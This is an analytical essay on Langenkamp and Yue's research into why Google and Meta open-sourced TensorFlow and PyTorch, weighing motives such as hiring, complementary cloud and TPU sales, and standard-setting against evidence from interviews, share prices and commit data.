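# Max Langenkamp and Daniel Yue on why Google and Meta open-sourced TensorFlow and PyTorch

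## The 2022 paper and its evidence

TensorFlow and PyTorch are machine learning frameworks, software libraries that developers use to define and train models. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook (now Meta) released PyTorch in 2016. Both are open source, which usually means that the code's licence lets anyone freely study, use, copy, modify and redistribute it. Osborne's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes this definition from the Open Source Initiative. Competitors such as Amazon or Microsoft could therefore build a product on TensorFlow and sell it without paying Google, even though Google had paid the engineers who developed TensorFlow.

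Frameworks are costly to write because they take over the hardest routine work in the field. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on arrays of numbers, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. To train it, a developer runs examples through the network, measures the error with a function L, and moves each parameter θ a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

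θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here η is the step size. The framework computes these derivatives automatically and sends the arithmetic to graphics chips (GPUs), which do it much faster than an ordinary processor. Without a framework, a developer would have to work out and program the derivatives for each new model.

### The authors and their method

In *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, a 2022 paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society, Max Langenkamp and Daniel Yue asked how free machine learning software affects AI and why large companies pay for it. They call this software MLOSS (machine learning open source software), a term that covers frameworks and other free tools for building models. Langenkamp was then a master's student at MIT and Yue a doctoral student at Harvard Business School. Yue's curriculum vitae lists the paper as an equal contribution. Now at Georgia Tech,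 Yue still studies why firms openly share knowledge without directly profiting from it.

Langenkamp's MIT thesis, *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (2022), came out of the same research and has the same title as the conference paper, but no co-author. He also summarized the research for the Effective Altruism Forum with his supervisor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

In that summary Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell complain that people who study AI progress look at computing power, data and talent but overlook software. They also criticise a common way of relating such inputs to AI progress, the Cobb-Douglas production function from economics. In its textbook form, Y = A · K^α · L^β, output Y is the product of capital K and labour L, each raised to a power, and general productivity A. A version for AI would multiply computing power, data, talent and so on. They object that such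 a formula treats the inputs as independent, when in practice they depend on one another. A framework such as PyTorch depends on a compiler, which translates the developer's code for the machine. The compiler depends on a shared format for describing models, and that format depends on the chip. They prefer a Wardley map, a diagram that starts from a use (here, building a deep learning model) and shows what each capability depends on.

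The evidence is qualitative. The researchers interviewed 23 people, described in the thesis as AI researchers and developers, and added company case studies and public remarks by well-known developers. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell do not say in the summary how they found the 23, who employed them, or how they sorted the answers into themes. Every participant called MLOSS tools a crucial part of their work and used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, a newer framework from Google. Even if the 23 were a random sample of the whole field, their unanimity would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about one practitioner in eight answering differently. If the researchers found them through colleagues and acquaintances, as interviewers often do, the answers are weaker evidence about the field.

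### Effects and forces

Langenkamp and Yue identify three effects of machine learning open-source software (MLOSS) on the field. It standardises the tools and techniques that most developers use, makes experimentation faster and more common, and creates communities.

Part of the claim about experimentation is that free tools save time. PyTorch Lightning, an add-on to PyTorch, summarises a model's weights, which spares a researcher hours of debugging. The other part is that a tool changes which ideas are easy to try. Early TensorFlow required a developer to define the whole calculation as a fixed graph before any data went in. PyTorch runs each line as it comes, like ordinary Python, so the calculation can take a different shape for every example. This suits a network such as the Tree-LSTM, which follows the grammatical tree of a sentence, because different sentences have different trees.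 Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell call such networks "previously unimaginable" in a graph-based system. This is too strong, since a determined programmer could work around the restriction, but PyTorch's developers did have the problem in mind. In *PyTorch*, the abstract of a 2017 conference talk, Chintala justified its dynamic design by the needs of "new-age AI research".

The communities form around forums and code repositories. Users report bugs, write teaching material and answer one another's questions. Some later contribute code, and the sponsoring company hires a few of them. A community can also resist its sponsor. The summary's example is Facebook's failed attempt to change the licence terms of React, its free library for building web interfaces.

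Langenkamp and Yue say that business incentives, "sociotechnical" forces and ideology shape MLOSS in turn. They give large companies three business reasons to fund it: hiring, indirect control over the ecosystem (influence over what other people build), and an increase in the value of what the company already has, through either better in-house technology or more demand for a related product such as cloud computing. Start-ups, they say, want a community and a complement to something they sell or plan to sell. They list standardisation as an effect of MLOSS but not as one of these reasons, which leaves open whether companies set out to achieve it.

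The sociotechnical forces come from the work and the people who do it. Usable tools tend to beat efficient ones, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell liken PyTorch's success to that of the C programming language over the more complete but more complicated Lisp. Some tasks also suit a shared tool better than others. Differentiation takes many tedious steps that hardly vary from model to model, so one implementation can serve everybody, whereas preparing a dataset takes few steps, which differ each time. Research fashion matters too, since a field focused on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) produces deep learning tools. These forces help to explain why a framework was among the first things that machine learning developers shared, and why one framework spread faster than another. Somebody still had to pay for it, and a shared differentiation library would have been just as useful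 if a university or a government had funded it.

### Ideology

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell use "ideology" to mean the visions and strongly held values, some of them religious, that motivate most of the key figures in MLOSS. The two main kinds they find are a wish to make things better for fellow developers and a wish to advance AI.

Langenkamp and Yue's example of service to other developers is Travis Oliphant, who created NumPy, a Python library for fast arithmetic on arrays. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Travis Oliphant*, the host introduces NumPy as the foundation of tensor-based machine learning in Python (a tensor is an array of numbers). Oliphant describes creating it as a public service, against the wishes of his advisers and peers at Brigham Young University. This is good evidence that conviction can produce important free software, because his career incentives discouraged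 the work. It is poor evidence about Google or Meta, because he was an academic using his own time, while they were companies paying employees.

A podcast interviewer asked Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, why Facebook sponsored the project. He replied that the company's laboratory, Facebook AI Research, had "a single point agenda", which was "to solve AI", and that this involved empowering other people to work on the problem. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell interpret this as a belief that solving AI would bring society enormous benefits, such as new drugs or new theorems. Facebook AI (2020) similarly described PyTorch as embracing "a philosophy of openness and collaborative research".

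Other Meta representatives have given different answers, several of which Osborne (2024) collects in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in 2023 that "Openness isn't altruism" and that Meta believed it was in its interest. He was defending the release of the language model Llama 2, so his remark bears on PyTorch only indirectly. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that PyTorch's wide use had "been very valuable for us".

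The speakers had different audiences. Researchers like to hear that a laboratory exists to solve AI, and shareholders like to hear that spending brings a return. The episode notes to TWIML AI's *Pytorch* (2017) also describe Chintala as a research engineer in the laboratory, and an engineer's reasons for building something may differ from his employer's reasons for funding it. Older research on open source supports this distinction. Andrea Bonaccorsi and Cristina Rossi, whose classification Osborne adopts, found that individuals act mostly from social and technological motives and companies mostly from economic and technological ones. Both sets of motives can contribute to a single decision, as when an engineer proposes releasing code because he believes in openness and an executive agrees because she expects it to make money. Ideology would then explain why the engineer made the proposal,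 and perhaps why good engineers wanted to work on the project, but not why the company funded it.

"Solving AI" is hard to separate from self-interest, because Meta can use whatever outsiders discover with free tools. We could distinguish the two motives if Meta stopped benefiting and had to choose whether to keep funding the work, but we can't tell from Chintala's or Zuckerberg's answer what it would do then.

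Hugging Face and H2O.ai, two companies that publish free AI tools, prefer to speak of "democratising AI". Osborne, following earlier work by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider spread of the profits, and a wider say in how it is governed. Releasing a framework widens use and participation but does not spread the profits. Releasing PyTorch also left decisions about it with Meta until the company handed the project to a foundation in 2022.

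### The estimate of $100 for every dollar

In the thesis, Langenkamp uses data on contributions to GitHub, where most open source developers keep their code, to compare the cost of MLOSS with its benefit to society. He concludes that the average dollar of investment corresponds to at least $100 of economic value worldwide, or $30 billion in 2022. Together, these figures imply spending of at most about $300 million that year. At an illustrative cost of $200,000 per developer, that would pay for 1,500 people working full time.

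Any calculation of this form depends heavily on its assumptions. A GitHub record shows who contributed code and when, but converting that to dollars requires assuming how many hours each contribution took and what an hour costs. The record also shows little or none of the management, computing bills and work that engineers did inside the company before publishing. If the true cost were double the estimate, the same benefits would give a benefit-to-cost ratio of 50.

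Benefits are even harder to measure, because doing so requires a comparison with a world that lacks the free tools. Suppose a company earns $1 million from a model that it trained in TensorFlow. The model also needed data, chips and engineers, and if any one of them had been missing, the company would have earned nothing. Crediting the whole million to the framework and then the whole million to the chips would count the same money twice. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell raise this problem of inputs that depend on one another as an objection to production functions, and it applies equally to a dollar value for MLOSS. The framework's contribution is the difference between the million and what the company would have earned with its next best option. In 2022 the next best option to TensorFlow was PyTorch, which was also free. So any single framework could have added little even if MLOSS as a whole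 was worth a great deal.

Even a correct figure would not explain why one firm pays. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* opens with a familiar problem from the economics of invention, which is that inventors bear the full cost of an innovation but receive only part of the benefit. If the value were 100 times the cost, a company that paid the full cost would break even by capturing 1% of the value. That low threshold may be one reason a company of Google's size can afford such projects. But a rival that paid nothing could also capture 1% and would come out ahead of the company that paid, so on these numbers each firm should prefer to wait for another to fund the project.

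Google's actual choice was narrower. It needed something like TensorFlow for its own products whether or not it published the code, so much of the cost was the same either way. Publishing made commercial sense if

B > S + R

where B is the benefit that comes only from publishing (recruits, outside improvements, sales of related products and so on), S is the extra cost of documenting the software and supporting outsiders, and R is the profit lost by helping rivals. The $30 billion enters this sum only to the extent that some of it flows back to Google.

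### What interviews can establish

Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what belongs in B, though they can't provide values for B, S and R. People who work with these tools every day notice things an outsider would miss. When users, maintainers and a chief executive addressing his shareholders all name the same benefit, it probably exists.

How much the participants could know about a sponsor's reasons depends on their role. A developer who uses PyTorch knows why she chose it. A maintainer employed by Meta knows what work his managers assigned and may have heard the arguments they made to senior management. Only the people who approved the budget know which alternatives they turned down. Langenkamp and Yue are fairly open about this, saying that their account of business incentives came from case studies combined with suggestions from interviewees. A user's suggestion about Google's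 strategy is an informed guess, and it will tend to favour benefits that users can see, such as a fellow contributor getting a job, over those that show up only in internal accounts.

Hindsight may also have shaped the evidence, because the research appeared in 2022, six or seven years after the releases, when the frameworks had already succeeded. Some of the benefits that participants described may have surprised the executives who approved the releases. At one point the summary treats a result as a motive, calling hiring an "obvious" reason for companies to pay on the grounds that many developers of the tools were once users. This shows that hiring followed the releases, but it would have followed even if Google had released TensorFlow for some other reason.

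Documents written before a decision avoid part of this problem. Osborne studied 43 AI projects that companies donated to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source software. He read the technical pitches written before the donations and the blog posts published afterwards, and also used a questionnaire and interviews. The pitches are free of hindsight, though their writers wanted the foundation to accept the projects. He found that individual developers inside the companies often championed the donations, which is consistent with engineers proposing them and executives approving them.

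To learn how much each motive mattered, researchers would need either the companies' internal budgets and the arguments over them, or an event that changed only one of the incentives. Meta's transfer of PyTorch to a foundation comes close to being such an event, and Yue later studied it with Frank Nagle.

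## Recruits, better technology and sales of related products

Some of the benefits in B, the gain that comes only from publishing, don't depend on influencing what other people build. A company can hire people who already know its software, use improvements made by outsiders, or sell more of a related product, such as cloud computing. Google could hope for all three from TensorFlow. Meta didn't sell cloud computing when it released PyTorch, so it could hope mainly for recruits and better software.

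### Recruiting

Langenkamp and Yue heard several stories of sponsors hiring people who began as users, but did not measure how often this happens. They have only a "general sense" that people find work through the forums and communities around open-source machine learning software.

Such hires could benefit an employer because it can read months of their real work before making an offer, and because they need less training. In *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation*, Logan Emery, Chan Lim and Shiwei Ye list both advantages and add that valuable employees may want to publish their work to build a reputation. A company that lets them publish may attract people who would otherwise choose a university or a more open competitor.

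If a company hires 500 engineers a year at a cost of $25,000 a month each, and each needs two months less training because the company's framework is public, it saves $25 million a year. But it would save nearly as much by adopting another popular framework. If Meta had used TensorFlow internally, it could have hired from the many people who already knew it. Running its own project lets Meta get to know the contributors better and offer a job to anyone who wants to work on PyTorch full time. This advantage is limited, because Google's recruiters can read a PyTorch contributor's public code as easily as Meta's can.

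Later research addresses the question only indirectly. Emery, Lim and Ye found that American public companies whose open source projects were worth more to them added employees faster over the following three years. That figure includes employees who had never worked with the company's open source code, and a company that expects to grow may both publish more code and hire more people. A direct test would compare recruits who had contributed to the project with similar engineers who had not, on how soon they became productive and how long they stayed.

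### Better in-house technology

Outsiders can improve a framework that the company itself uses. On GitHub, a user can change a copy of the code and send the owner a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the original. If the maintainers accept it, the company gets a fix that it only had to review. Users also run the software on data and machines that the company's engineers would never have tried, which exposes faults that internal testing misses. Chintala has spoken publicly about how closely the community shaped PyTorch's early development.

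Easier use of outside research is a less visible benefit, but it may matter more to Meta. When a university group publishes a new kind of model with PyTorch code, Meta's engineers can run it at once and adapt it to their products. If Meta had kept PyTorch private, the group would have used another framework and Meta would have had to rewrite the code. This benefit grows with the number of researchers who use PyTorch, even if none of them fixes bugs in it.

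As an example, Langenkamp and Yue say that Meta's face recognition and image captioning "have significantly improved as a result of sharing PyTorch", but they give no measurements. Better chips, larger datasets and published research would have improved these systems even if Meta had kept PyTorch private. Sharing PyTorch could plausibly have improved them further, but the example doesn't tell us by how much.

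Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders in 2023 that PyTorch's wide use had been very valuable to Meta, which supports the general claim. Executives have legal reasons not to mislead investors, so the remark carries some weight. But "very valuable" is too vague to disprove, and a remark from 2023 can't show that Meta foresaw the benefit in 2016.

*Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development* reports a broader measurement, covering 977 American high-tech firms from 2001 to 2025. Firms that began to develop products openly on GitHub raised their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a firm sells, by 4–5% on average. The main method, staggered difference-in-differences, compares the change in gross margin at firms that adopted open development with the change over the same period at firms that never did or had not yet done so. The proposed explanation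 is that open development makes a firm's own programmers more productive, to an extent that depends on how much outsiders take part.

This supports the idea that outside help can improve a company's financial results, but the average covers many kinds of software, so it doesn't show what PyTorch earned for Meta. Gross margin also normally excludes research and development spending, which would include most of the cost of writing a framework, so a firm could report a higher gross margin and still lose money on a free project.

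### Complements

A complement is a product that becomes more valuable when another product gets cheaper or more widely used. Free frameworks let more people train neural networks, and training takes computing power, which cloud companies rent out. Hugging Face, for example, gave away popular packages for working with language models, and in 2022 it earned more than it spent because it charged customers for training and running models and for consulting.

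A company that funds a framework only to sell a complement needs

m · ΔQ > C

where C is the yearly cost of the framework, ΔQ is the extra sales of the complement that the framework causes, and m is the profit margin on those sales. Take an invented framework that costs $50 million a year, and a cloud business with a margin of 25%. The framework must bring in more than $200 million of extra sales a year, since a quarter of $200 million is $50 million. Sales to customers who would have come anyway don't count.

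The company needs fewer extra sales to break even if it would have built the software for its own use anyway. If a private version would have cost $40 million, publishing costs only $10 million more, and $40 million of extra sales covers that. But customers can also run TensorFlow on computers rented from competitors such as Amazon. If Google receives a tenth of the new spending on computing, TensorFlow must generate $2 billion of spending to bring Google $200 million. Google therefore gains more if its competitors can't supply the related product, or if the framework runs best on Google's own machines.

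Langenkamp and Yue give Colab, a Google service for writing and running Python in a web browser, as an example of a complement. They write that TensorFlow's popularity has "plausibly" increased Colab's use. That is likely, but people who use Colab for free cost Google money until some of them pay for faster chips or move larger jobs to Google's cloud. Colab also runs PyTorch, so Google can earn money from Colab users who have never used TensorFlow.

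TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips that Google designed for neural networks, fit the theory better. Amazon can rent out machines that run TensorFlow, but if TensorFlow makes customers want TPUs, the sale goes to Google. TPU sales can't have been an immediate reason for releasing TensorFlow in 2015, because Google did not yet rent the chips to customers. They better explain why Google kept paying for TensorFlow.

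But researchers moved to PyTorch, which most of them ran on Nvidia's GPUs. According to TechInformed's *Google moves to make TPUs feel native to PyTorch*, PyTorch could already run on TPUs through an add-on, PyTorch/XLA. The add-on is documented as requiring "only minimal changes", but in practice many teams still had to do considerable extra engineering. In *Google Challenges Nvidia by Adjusting Its TPUs to Meta's PyTorch* (December 2025), Reuters cited people familiar with the project who said Google was trying to make its chips run PyTorch better and so weaken Nvidia's hold on the market. Google was working closely with Meta and considering whether to publish parts of the code. The following April, Google engineers Basile, Ko and colleagues presented the software in *TorchTPU* (2026) as a way to run PyTorch "natively" on TPUs, at a time when developers spread models over clusters of around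 100,000 chips.

This is stronger evidence for the complement motive than the story about Colab. Google is paying engineers to make PyTorch, which Meta created, more useful, and the obvious return is chip sales. Reuters describes TPU sales as a crucial source of growth in Google's cloud revenue. The project also shows a weakness in a complement strategy built on TensorFlow. To sell TPUs, Google needs them to work well with whatever framework customers prefer, and owning TensorFlow did not stop customers from preferring another. Google is now paying to reach PyTorch's users after already paying for TensorFlow. Nvidia sold chips to users of either framework without owning one.

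TensorFlow may still have been a good investment. PyTorch did not exist in 2015, Google needed a framework for its own products, and TensorFlow may have earned back its cost before users left. But any forecast of extra sales that assumed users would stay was too high.

Meta is the hard case for this theory because it earned its money from advertising, and training a model in PyTorch doesn't make an outsider want to buy an advertisement on Facebook. PyTorch may have led to better AI that improved Facebook's choice of posts and advertisements, so that advertisers paid more, but Meta would then have gained by improving its own technology. If we also call that a complement, the term covers anything that eventually raises profits and no longer helps to explain why some companies publish their software and others don't.

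Langenkamp and Yue count better technology and sales of related products as one motive, so it seems to fit both companies. Only Google had a product to sell alongside its framework, but Meta funded a framework too, so a company can have sufficient reason to fund one without selling a related product.

### What share prices can show

Emery, Lim and Ye tried to measure what a company gains from all of these benefits together. They matched 1,281 American public firms to about 168,000 public repositories (project folders on GitHub) up to 2023. For the 29,543 original repositories with a usable release date and share price, they looked at how the firm's shares moved, relative to the market, over the three days that began with the release. Their estimate of a repository's value is

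ξ = (1/N) · E[v | R] · M

where M is the firm's market value on the day before, N is the number of repositories it released that day, R is the three-day return, and E[v | R] is the part of that return that they attribute to the release. In the December 2024 version of the study, the average repository was worth $842,849 to its owner and the whole sample nearly $25 billion. Amazon and Microsoft each accounted for nearly $8 billion.

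Share prices move for many reasons, so the authors checked whether their estimates contained any information. Repositories that later became one standard deviation more popular had estimated values 8.9% higher at release. When the authors assigned random release dates 500 times, the link with popularity was never as strong.

The dollar amounts are less convincing. The average return over the three days was 0.12%, but the average return attributed to the release was 0.27%. The second figure can be larger because the method assumes that every release has a positive value, even one that lost the company money. The amounts also seem inconsistent with the formula. For a company worth $100 billion that releases one repository in a day, the median attributed return of 0.14% implies a value of $140 million, but the most valuable repositories in the sample are valued at about $12 million. Either the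 procedure scales the values down in a further step or the reported amounts are far too low. Comparisons between repositories are safer, because an error that shrank every value by the same factor would not affect them.

For one of those comparisons, the authors had the language model GPT-4o score each repository from 0 to 1 by how far it complemented its owner's commercial products. More than half scored at least 0.5, but stand-alone projects tended to be more valuable, so the authors conclude that complementarity is not a main source of value. I expect many of the high-scoring repositories are small connectors and code samples for a paid service. Each could be worth little even if the service depended on having hundreds of them.

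A company can hope that a framework will increase its cloud sales without saying so in the framework's GitHub description, so a low score would not rule out that motive.

Even perfect scores would measure what investors expected rather than what managers intended. A share price can rise because investors expect better recruits, better software or more cloud sales, and the rise alone doesn't show which. The study also found that firms with less competition got more value from their repositories. This fits the condition B > S + R, since a firm with few rivals loses little by helping them, but another possible explanation is that such firms are more willing to release their best work.

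### Released language models

Companies also release the weights of language models, the learned numbers that let others run and adapt them. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared major models on a common benchmark and found that a model 10 points out of 100 ahead of the best open model was 10–11 percentage points less likely to have its weights released. For-profit organisations were less likely than others to release a model's weights, but large technology companies were about 20% more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, other things being equal.

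Habibi argues that a company that releases its model gives up the income from charging for access for a time, but gains faster progress later, because outsiders improve the technology and the company can use the improvements in its own products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that charging for access would earn $100 million. A small firm earns $1 billion from products that could use the model, and outside work would raise that by 2%, or $20 million, so it keeps the model closed. A firm with $20 billion of such products would gain $400 million at the same rate, so it releases the model. A firm with $100 billion has so many engineers of its own that outsiders would add only 0.05%, or $50 million, so it also keeps the model closed. This matches the pattern Habibi predicts, in which medium-sized firms, measured by their share of the products that could use the model, are the most likely to publish.

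Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the possible uses of language models, which would explain why some of them publish. Meta again fits the in-house motive, since Zuckerberg spoke of building generative AI into "every single one of our products" and did not expect much revenue soon from LLaMA, the company's language model. Habibi also found that researchers who worked on language models became more active after LLaMA's release, so outsiders did the work that the theory relies on.

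The reasons for open-sourcing frameworks apply only partly to language models. TensorFlow entered a field that already had free alternatives, such as Theano and Torch, so Google gave up little by not charging for it. The owner of a leading language model gives up much more by releasing it, because it could sell access instead. Companies also benefit less directly from outsiders' improvements to a language model. Meta can merge a bug fix into PyTorch and run it the next day, whereas an outsider's adapted version of LLaMA mostly offers methods and data that Meta must then apply to its next model. Google's practice at the time of the study was consistent with both differences. It had given TensorFlow away in full, but it released smaller language models and kept its largest ones closed.

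## Setting standards and steering what others build

A company that gives away a framework may also influence what other people build with it, through standardisation, where most developers come to use the same tool, or through steering, where the company decides how the tool develops. One can exist without the other. Almost everyone who does machine learning in Python relies on NumPy, for example, but no company decides how it develops. Hugging Face can steer any library it owns, even one with fifty users. A company gains most from steering a standard, because its decisions then affect most of the field.

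Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell see standardisation in the models people build, the frameworks they choose and how those frameworks feel to use. A network with a million parameters was once a feat of engineering, but by 2022 any researcher with the right hardware could download one with over 170 billion. In 2016 MXNet, Theano, TensorFlow and Torch all had many users, but by 2022 Western developers had settled on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell treat this standardisation as an effect of free software, not a motive for funding it.

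### Did Google want a standard?

A tool's popularity doesn't show whether the company set out to create a standard or merely benefited from one. Better evidence of its intent is what the company said before it knew the outcome, and spending that would pay off only if outsiders adopted the tool.

When Google released TensorFlow, Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, told Wired he hoped outside developers would take it up as "a good way of expressing machine learning algorithms" of many kinds and would help improve it (*Google Just Open Sourced TensorFlow, Its Artificial Intelligence Engine*, 2015). Because Dean said this before TensorFlow succeeded, it is good evidence that Google wanted wide adoption. But wanting TensorFlow to be "a good way" is a weaker aim than wanting it to be the standard way, and the hope for outside help reflects a different motive, to improve Google's own technology.

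Google's announcements don't mention a standard. In *TensorFlow*, Dean and Monga (2015) explained that Google's previous system, DistBelief, depended so heavily on its internal infrastructure that researchers could hardly share their code outside the company. In its announcement of the release, also titled *TensorFlow*, Google said it hoped people would exchange ideas "through working code rather than just research papers". Exchanging working code requires a tool that both sides can run, though it doesn't have to be Google's.

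Rajat Monga, who led the TensorFlow team, gave a more commercial reason on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019. Google had often published papers about its internal systems without releasing the code. Outsiders then wrote free versions, such as Hadoop and HBase, which became popular. When Google later sold access to Bigtable, the database HBase was modeled on, it had to offer HBase's interface because customers already knew it. Monga thought that interface was worse. He saw releasing TensorFlow as a chance to push "a good standard forward".

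We can put this reason into a formula. Let A be the cost to Google of adapting to somebody else's standard, p the probability of having to do so if it keeps its framework private, and q the probability if it publishes. Publishing is then worth

(p − q) · A

on this ground alone. If A is $100 million, p is 90% and q is 50% (invented numbers), that comes to $40 million. Google could gain this without steering anybody. The gamble also seems to have failed, since Google is now paying to make PyTorch run well on its TPUs.

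Monga gave his account in hindsight, but some of Google's earlier behaviour supports it. By late 2014, a year before the release, the team thought they would probably publish TensorFlow and had begun to plan for it. Monga also recalled that early users loved the documentation, which was far better than that of the academic frameworks. Google's engineers needed some documentation themselves, but writing good tutorials for outsiders is worthwhile only if they use the software.

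Outsiders immediately suspected that Google wanted to set a standard. The Register's *Google open sources machine learning software* (2015) suggested that Google wanted to recruit TensorFlow's users and make its approach to machine learning more common. Wired Campus' *What Google's New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research* reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called the release "part of a platform ploy". Neither The Register nor Etzioni had access to Google's internal discussions, so these are informed guesses.

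Muñoz Ferrandis and Duque Lizarralde, in *Open sourcing AI*, argue that large technology companies use open AI platforms to standardise the technology and eventually control essential layers of software. They cite Android, which Google made a de facto standard for phones while keeping parts of its development closed. But a phone maker needs Google's permission to include its app store, whereas a company that has downloaded TensorFlow can run it without further permission. Android is therefore better evidence that Google values setting standards than that TensorFlow gave it similar control.

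Meta's motive may have been more defensive. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) cites Langenkamp and Yue for the claim that TensorFlow's quality prompted Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to release their own frameworks. A company in Meta's position could reasonably fear building its products on a standard that Google controlled, even if it did not want to control one itself.

### How a host company steers

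Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell admit that indirect control is harder to explain than hiring. Their examples of such control are which hardware PyTorch supports and whether Hugging Face prioritizes Google's TPUs or rival chips from Graphcore, a British company.

Hardware support matters because a framework needs code for each operation, such as multiplying two arrays, on each type of chip. If nobody has written a fast version of a common operation for a new chip, every model that uses that operation will run slowly on the chip, however good it is. Default settings also matter because many users never change them. The host company, which owns the project and employs most of its maintainers, also decides which features its engineers work on first. The maintainers review outsiders' code, so they can reject a change or leave it waiting for months.

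When TensorFlow came out, Gary Bradski, the president of the computer vision project OpenCV, asked whether Google would "control the official version by fiat". Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) offer the most detailed answer in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*. They studied co-opetition, or cooperation between companies that also compete, in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and adapting trained models.

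They collected every commit (a recorded change to the code) up to 12 September 2022, when PyTorch still counted as Meta's project. They removed automated commits and identified contributors' employers from email addresses, GitHub profiles and web searches. They treated two companies as collaborating if their developers changed the same file during the same release cycle. They also sent 350 invitations to contributors outside the host companies and interviewed the ten who accepted.

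Meta made 84% of the commits to PyTorch, Google 85% of those to TensorFlow and Hugging Face 91% of those to Transformers, with outside companies making the rest. But the same study found that Google wrote only 34% of TensorFlow's lines of code, which implies that the average outside commit was about eleven times as large as Google's. Line counts can also mislead, since a developer can add thousands of lines by copying in a file.

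The outside share also overstates how independent the contributors were. The largest contributor to PyTorch after Meta was Quansight, a consultancy that Meta paid to work on it.

Neither count shows who made the decisions, because a host that wrote a fifth of the code could still refuse the rest. The interviews are more informative. Google discussed plans for TensorFlow internally, without outsiders. One contributor who was updating TensorFlow's data-loading tools understood that task but could not see the roadmap for the whole project. Contributors found Meta more open to discussion, but its maintainers also met privately with selected companies about forthcoming releases. Meta could also settle disputes between rival chip makers. An engineer who had worked on PyTorch for one of them recalled that when an AMD bug slowed the team down, they would ask Meta to confine AMD's changes to AMD's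 own part of the code.

The host can also change the licence. Hugging Face did this to its text-generation-inference software without consulting the community, and one interviewee's start-up stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects. The start-up and a handful of other companies made a fork, an independent copy they could develop under the old terms. Hugging Face restored the open licence in 2024.

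Ten interviews can establish that hosts have these powers, but not whether Google or Meta funded a framework to gain them. None of the ten people worked for a host when they were invited, and the sample included no senior decision-makers.

A popular framework can also influence companies without its host deciding anything. *Towards Understanding Open and Coopetitive Platform Ecosystems*, a 2025 network analysis of TensorFlow, places Google at the centre, followed by the chip makers Arm, Intel, Nvidia and AMD. It concludes that companies are often "forced" to help a competitor's project to protect sales of their own products. If TensorFlow runs badly on Intel's processors, Intel loses customers, so Intel pays engineers to fix the problem and Google gets the improvement free.

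Google had to cooperate for a similar reason. Interviewees explained to Osborne and colleagues that Google helped make TensorFlow run well on Nvidia's GPUs, even though it had its own TPUs to sell, because users might otherwise have moved to PyTorch.

### When users refuse

Many users moved to PyTorch anyway, partly because early TensorFlow used a fixed graph. Monga recalled that his team had tried a simpler design without a graph, but could not see how to put its models into products. Google therefore chose a default that suited its own production systems. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's interviewees found the graph counter-intuitive and said this led them to PyTorch. In 2019, Google made step-by-step execution the default in TensorFlow 2.0, as it was in PyTorch.

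A user will put up with an unwelcome decision by the host as long as

c · T < K

where c is what the decision costs the user each year, T is the number of years the user expects to keep using the tool, and K is the one-off cost of switching. Suppose that an awkward default wastes 5% of the time of ten engineers who cost $240,000 a year each. That is $120,000 a year. If switching would cost $400,000, the team should stay if it expects to use the framework for three years and leave if it expects to use it for four.

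Researchers often start new code for a new paper, so K is small for them, and a student choosing a first framework has almost nothing to lose. Businesses have more to lose, and Monga said that some were still running models three or four years old and wanted stability above all. This may be why TensorFlow's design drove away researchers first, and it suggests that a host can steer companies with old systems more easily than it can steer researchers. TensorFlow 2.0 also made K smaller by making the two frameworks feel more alike, so it was easier to switch between them. One way of writing models became standard, and neither company could keep it to itself.

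The dispute over React's licence shows that users can resist by threatening to switch, without actually switching. In 2014 Facebook adopted a licence under which anyone who sued it over patents could lose the right to use Facebook's patents in React. In 2017 the Apache Software Foundation barred software with that licence from its projects, and the company behind WordPress prepared to abandon React. Facebook gave in and adopted the standard MIT licence, but the pressure came from organisations large enough for it to notice.

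By June 2022, PyTorch accounted for 62% of the published implementations of research papers, TensorFlow for 7% and JAX for 1%. Among papers that used one of the three, PyTorch's share was 89%. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell took the figures from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code. The figures exclude commercial products, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought they understated JAX's growing use. There is no comparable figure for 2026 because Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025. Google's work to bring PyTorch to its TPUs suggests that customers still prefer PyTorch.

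### Did free tools favour deep learning?

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that free tools have also influenced which kind of AI people study. Good tools make deep learning easier, which attracts researchers and employers, and their work leads to better tools. If they are right, deep learning is popular partly because of its software and partly because of its scientific merit.

Langenkamp and Yue compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular free tool for automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search. Installing Fast Downward required some knowledge of operating systems, and most of their searches about its bugs found no answer, so they had to use the project's own forum. On the job site Indeed, they found more than 15,000 vacancies that mentioned deep learning,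 40 that mentioned probabilistic programming (writing statistical models as programs) and 8 that mentioned automated planning.

These figures fit the argument, but they would look much the same if deep learning had simply worked better, since companies would then have hired more specialists and paid for better tools. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how planning would have done with similar support, which Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard to determine.

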